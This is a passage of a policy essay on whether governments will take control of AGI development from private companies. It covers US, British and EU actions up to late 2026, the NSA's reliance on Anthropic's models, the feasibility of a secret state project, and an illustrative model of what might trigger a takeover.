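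| | Disbelief | Concealment | Reliance on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Modest sums for ordinary AI research | Large secret spending on chips and electricity | Growing payments to companies, little for training models |
| Hiring | Few specialists in frontier AI | Leading researchers disappear from public work | People who can test, buy and adapt models |
| Secrecy | Little to hide | The project's existence is secret | Some uses are secret, but not who makes the models |
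| Contracts | Ordinary software | Front companies and vague purchases | Security clearances, early access and company staff on site |

The 2021 Effective Altruism Forum essay *Why don't governments seem to mind that companies are explicitly trying to make AGIs?* assumes that officials dismissed talk of AGI as marketing. Several companies openly said they were building AGI, yet governments treated them like any other promising AI business. Governments would have reacted very differently to a company that announced a private nuclear arsenal. One reader compared the talk of AGI to SpaceX's plan to colonise Mars, which governments can ignore while taking the company's rockets seriously. The essay also warns that such inattention can end quickly, particularly in the United States.

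An incompetent government could look much like one that did not believe in AGI. Dominic Cummings, who became the British prime minister's chief adviser in July 2019, had argued earlier that year in *On the referendum #31* that governments struggle with new technologies mainly because they find it hard to change how they manage and operate. Such a government might believe in AGI and announce ambitious programmes, but get little out of them.

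### Carrigan's objection and Bostrom's caveat

Carrigan objects that technology firms already had ties to the national security system. Bostrom had partly addressed this in the passage Carrigan quotes. He attributes the agencies' inattention to disbelief only "if they are indeed not paying (much) attention", which leaves open the possibility that the agencies were hiding their interest. But this caveat doesn't cover agencies that already buy from the developers.

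Carrigan was right about the ties. In 2013, a year before *Superintelligence* came out, the CIA hired Amazon to build it a cloud-computing system for about $600 million. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google worked on it until its employees protested.

However, these contracts were for data storage and image recognition. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company whose founders openly wanted to build AGI, and neither the British nor the American government stopped the sale. Governments could therefore work closely with technology companies and still take little interest in the companies' plans for AGI. Bostrom was probably right about what officials believed in 2014, even if he underestimated how easily they could obtain the technology.

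In November 2026, Ackerman made a point similar to Carrigan's when he complained that the AI industry was embedding itself in the security state. He thinks this makes public ownership more urgent, though it could also make public ownership less likely.

### When American indifference ended

The US government was never indifferent to AI in general. SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025) cites a $2 billion campaign to develop the next generation of AI, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced in 2018. DARPA publicised the campaign and spread the money over many projects, which is consistent with a government that considered AI useful but did not expect a company to build AGI soon.

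The US government began visibly monitoring frontier developers in October 2023, when President Biden ordered those training the largest models to report to it. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but a directive Biden issued on 24 October 2024 survived much longer. In that directive, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2024) observed that the recent transformation of AI had occurred "mostly outside of Government". He told intelligence agencies to identify where foreign states could disrupt the AI supply chain, and told the Commerce Department to lead voluntary tests of frontier models before release. These tests would cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the models' ability to act autonomously, while the Energy Department would assess nuclear risks.

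Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, explained the thinking behind the memorandum on the same day (Sullivan, 2024, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Artificial Intelligence*). Some experts had told him AI could improve exponentially "well within this decade", while others expected progress to slow or stop. He wanted a policy that would work in either case. He also thought it was good that taxpayers did not have to pay the full cost of training models, which could be "staggeringly high".

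Sullivan's speech is strong evidence that by late 2024 the top of the American government did not simply disbelieve in superintelligence. Bostrom had expected agencies to act once scientists saw a substantial chance of it, without waiting for certainty. Sullivan took such a chance seriously, and his government responded with tests, better security and more purchases. Some of his colleagues went further, including Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, who told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that extraordinarily capable systems would probably arrive during Trump's presidency.

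Trump's administration took three major steps in ten days in June 2026, ending with the order that took Fable 5 offline. The first was the 2 June order on voluntary access to new models. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, it gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyberdefence agency 60 days to set up secret tests of hacking abilities that would determine which models the order covered. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reported that the White House had abruptly postponed an almost identical order in late May, after inviting technology executives.

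Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. That is true of the White House, but the Commerce Department's specialists had been testing models throughout. The new tests would reveal less about AGI than the 2024 programme could, because they measure only hacking. A system could nearly match skilled people at most mental work and still fall below the threshold if it were poor at breaking into computers.

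On 5 June Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It directs agencies to buy the most advanced models from several companies and to make sure no supplier can disable or alter a system the armed forces depend on. Agencies should end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. Officials must also plan secure computing centres and recruit more AI specialists, including a reserve of outside experts.

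Most of this is consistent with the government relying on companies. The memorandum allows agencies to develop AI themselves when security or the task makes a commercial product unsuitable, but treats this as the exception. It also offers companies help with vetting staff and protecting data centres, which would make less sense if the government were secretly trying to replace them. Both presidents' memoranda provide for classified annexes, so the published text isn't enough to rule out a secret project.

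The date when American indifference ended therefore depends on which government action marks its end. The government was visibly monitoring frontier developers by October 2023 and first forced one to withdraw a model in June 2026. It had not visibly begun to build AGI by early December 2026.

### The NSA's use of Anthropic's models

The best evidence that the government relied on private developers is the NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos. The agency is part of the Pentagon, yet it was using the model in April 2026 while the Pentagon defended its ban on Anthropic in court. *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (Kanchwala, 2026) cites one source who described wider use across the department. The NSA was keeping its use of the model quiet, although the model came from a well-known commercial developer. Anthropic had publicly named only 12 of the organisations with access, and the NSA was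 not among them.

According to Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were reportedly working inside the NSA by early June, and the agency used Mythos for offensive cyber operations. Later that month the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 while using it to find software weaknesses, according to California Telegraph's *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool*. That article deserves some caution because it reprints a summary of a New York Times report by the Russian state broadcaster RT, but it is consistent with Anthropic's decision to switch the model off for everyone.

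The NSA seems to have needed Anthropic's model. An agency with an equally good model of its own would have had little reason to bring in a banned company's engineers, and could have kept working when Mythos 5 went offline. Another agency could still have had such a model, since officials often keep secret programmes even from colleagues with high clearances, but the NSA is one of the most likely places for one.

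### Belief without a takeover

Warnings became much more urgent in November 2026. Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* who now leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He expected coming models to automate AI research and warned that people could lose control of them. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, said Congress had "maybe a year" to act.

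Wang is an executive with a product to sell, but Hinton is the kind of prestigious scientist whose warnings Bostrom expected to influence governments. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Her proposal would stop the companies' most advanced work without transferring it to the state. A few weeks is too short to judge how the government as a whole will respond.

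### Britain and the European Union

British indifference ended in 2023, when the government set up a taskforce on frontier AI that became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The institute tests companies' models before and after release. According to Axios, as cited in The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*, Britain's intelligence services also got access to Anthropic's Mythos model through the institute, so Britain, like the United States, was relying on a private developer.

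Cummings's career shows that one official who takes AGI seriously may have little effect on policy. He wrote about AGI safety before he joined the prime minister's staff, and he was one of the most powerful people in the government until he left in late 2020. Yet for more than two years after that, Britain made no visible effort to control AGI.

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a budget conference that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but now expected it in 2026. That was sooner than most American officials had endorsed in public. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to tell the Commission about models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

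However, the EU could hardly respond in the way Bostrom predicted. It has no army or intelligence agency comparable to a large country's, its treaties leave rules on property ownership to member states, and the leading developers are mostly American or Chinese. Its leaders could believe in AGI and fear dependence on foreigners but still have nothing to nationalise.

### Whether a government could hide a rival project

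A secret project would need enough computing power to compete with the leading companies. Epoch put the largest operating AI data centre at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. That could power roughly 473,000 advanced chips, at about two kilowatts each including networking and cooling. A data centre of that size would cost about $47 billion, assuming $50 billion per gigawatt for the chips, buildings and everything else. That is near the upper estimate for the whole Manhattan Project in today's money.

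A government might hide a smaller data centre more easily. The NSA's data centre in Utah, which opened in 2014, can draw about 65 megawatts. The table compares the largest AI data centre with a secret one the size of the Utah centre, using the same assumptions about chips and cost.

| | Largest known AI data centre | Secret data centre the size of Utah's |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 946 megawatts | 65 megawatts |
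| Chips | 473,000 | 32,500 |
| Cost | $47 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Electricity use, in American homes | 790,000 | 54,000 |
| Time to complete a training run that takes the larger centre 100 days | 100 days | About four years |

The smaller project could do useful research, but it would fall far behind unless its researchers found much more efficient methods. To match the largest data centre, the government would need about 15 sites like the smaller one, with very fast connections between them. DARPA's $2 billion campaign would have paid for less than two-thirds of one such site.

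American intelligence agencies could fund a larger project. They received about $106 billion in 2024, so spreading the $47 billion over three years would take about 15 per cent of their annual budget. But Congress's intelligence committees would probably have to know about it, and the few companies that make nearly all the most advanced chips would notice an order for half a million, even if they did not know who the final customer was.

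The project would also need people, who might reveal it. Aschenbrenner expected a few hundred researchers in the core team of a government project run openly. If a hidden project employed 2,000 people who knew its purpose, including engineers and guards, and each had a one in 10,000 chance of revealing it in any year, the chance of at least one leak in three years would be 1 − *e*^(−2,000 × 0.0001 × 3), or about 45 per cent. Construction workers would add little to the risk if nobody told them what they were building, as happened at the Manhattan Project's plants.

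Rivals can detect a secret project when researchers disappear from public work, even if nobody leaks. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. To stay hidden, an AI project would similarly have to recruit prominent people without making rivals wonder why those people had stopped publishing or left well-paid jobs.

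Satellite images don't show what a data centre's computers are training, so a government could disguise its project as a commercial one. Inspectors might count every large building in a country and still not know which contained the leading project. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the ambiguous period before AGI could be more dangerous than the race itself, and stresses the limits of traditional arms control.

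The disguise would conflict with the need for security. *America's Superintelligence Project* argues that a government project needs a new data centre with security built in from the start, and should work with intelligence officers who disrupt similar projects abroad. A new, heavily guarded site would attract attention, while rented space in an existing data centre would be harder to protect.

A government could avoid most of these costs by copying a company's finished model and adapting it in secret. It would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than it would need to train one from scratch. This is the most plausible kind of hidden project, though it would still rely on a company's work. A fully independent rival to the leading companies is much less likely.

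### What could trigger a takeover

If governments have been relying on companies to develop AGI, stronger belief in AGI may not be enough to make them take over. Officials would also have to conclude that relying on companies no longer served them.

A severe incident could lead a government to take over AGI development, but responses to past disasters have varied. About ten weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed a law replacing most private airport screeners with federal staff. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, regulators tightened the rules but left nuclear reactors with their owners. The government could hire and train screeners quickly, whereas power companies had expertise that was hard to replace. AI developers also have such expertise, so an accident would more likely lead to a shutdown or stricter rules than to a takeover. If a company's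 leaders had deliberately misused their AI, though, the government would have a better reason to replace them.

War creates a need for rapid production and secrecy, and it makes voters more willing to accept state control. After the First World War, the American government returned the railways to their owners but kept the dam and factories it had built itself at Muscle Shoals, Alabama. Kim recounts in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that President Wilson began the project because German submarines threatened imports of an ingredient for explosives. Henry Ford tried to acquire the factories and lease the dam in 1921, but Congress rejected his offer, and they later became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company.

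A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would give a government an especially strong reason to intervene. Existing chips would be hard to replace, and officials might decide who could use them. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an exercise in Paris in which 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers simulated an AI race. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that this had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. A single game can't predict a war, but it illustrates how a policy meant to slow a rival could help cause the emergency that leads a government to take control.

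Mass unemployment could make nationalisation popular, as Alex Karp warned. But a government with millions of unemployed citizens would need money more urgently than control over how companies train models. Kim mentions taxes on robots and public holdings of non-voting shares, both of which would leave the companies in charge. The think tank CNAS (2026), which assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, recommends programmes to cushion its effects on society. Nationalisation becomes more likely if voters want to stop the automation itself, or if the companies use their influence to block taxes.

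Very large profits would make the companies more tempting to seize. Oil-producing countries nationalised much of the industry in the early 1970s, when the value of their oil was rising and foreign companies controlled production. But rich democracies have usually preferred to tax unusually high profits, which avoids paying compensation. The R Street Institute's Adam Thierer says that people have demanded far-reaching political control in every major technological revolution, citing safety, security, jobs or shared wealth. Most of those demands did not end in public ownership.

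A company that pulled far ahead of its rivals would alarm officials more directly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* agrees with Christiano that a government could take over such a company by force, and concludes that a state project is more likely than a private one to become a de facto world government. But officials would only see the company's lead if they were watching the right measures. Tests of hacking ability and frequent use of the company's products might not show them how quickly it was automating its own research.

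### How long private development might last

*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an essay from March 2025, reports that many AI safety researchers were certain governments would not intervene soon enough to matter, while others were equally certain they would. The essay predicts that governments will pursue AGI and try to stop others from building it. According to the essay, existing American law is adequate for this, which seems optimistic given the steel seizure case.

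Surveys of AI experts are mostly about when AGI will arrive, so they give little evidence about who will own it. A useful question about nationalisation would also have to define control. Researchers could ask, for example, when a government will make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying the leading model. That definition would include strict soft nationalisation but exclude a minority shareholding.

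An example with invented probabilities shows which assumptions matter most.

| Trigger | Chance that it happens in a year | Chance that it leads to government control | Combined chance in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe incident | 15 per cent | 10 per cent | 1.5 per cent |
| War between major powers | 3 per cent | 40 per cent | 1.2 per cent |
| Mass unemployment | 5 per cent | 10 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
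| Very large profits | 30 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.3 per cent |
| One company far ahead | 5 per cent | 40 per cent | 2.0 per cent |

If the small overlaps don't matter, the total chance of a takeover is 5.5 per cent a year. Private development would then have a 75 per cent chance of lasting five years, and the chance of a takeover would reach 50 per cent after about 12 years. If the chance of war were doubled, it would reach 50 per cent after ten years. If the chance that one company pulls far ahead were 20 per cent a year instead of 5, it would do so in less than six.

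The yearly chance would probably rise as AI improved, so private development could end sooner than these averages suggest. Aschenbrenner's forecast requires a much higher chance from the start, about 29 per cent a year for even odds of a takeover between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. However, the joint venture he imagines might leave companies making more than half of the important decisions.
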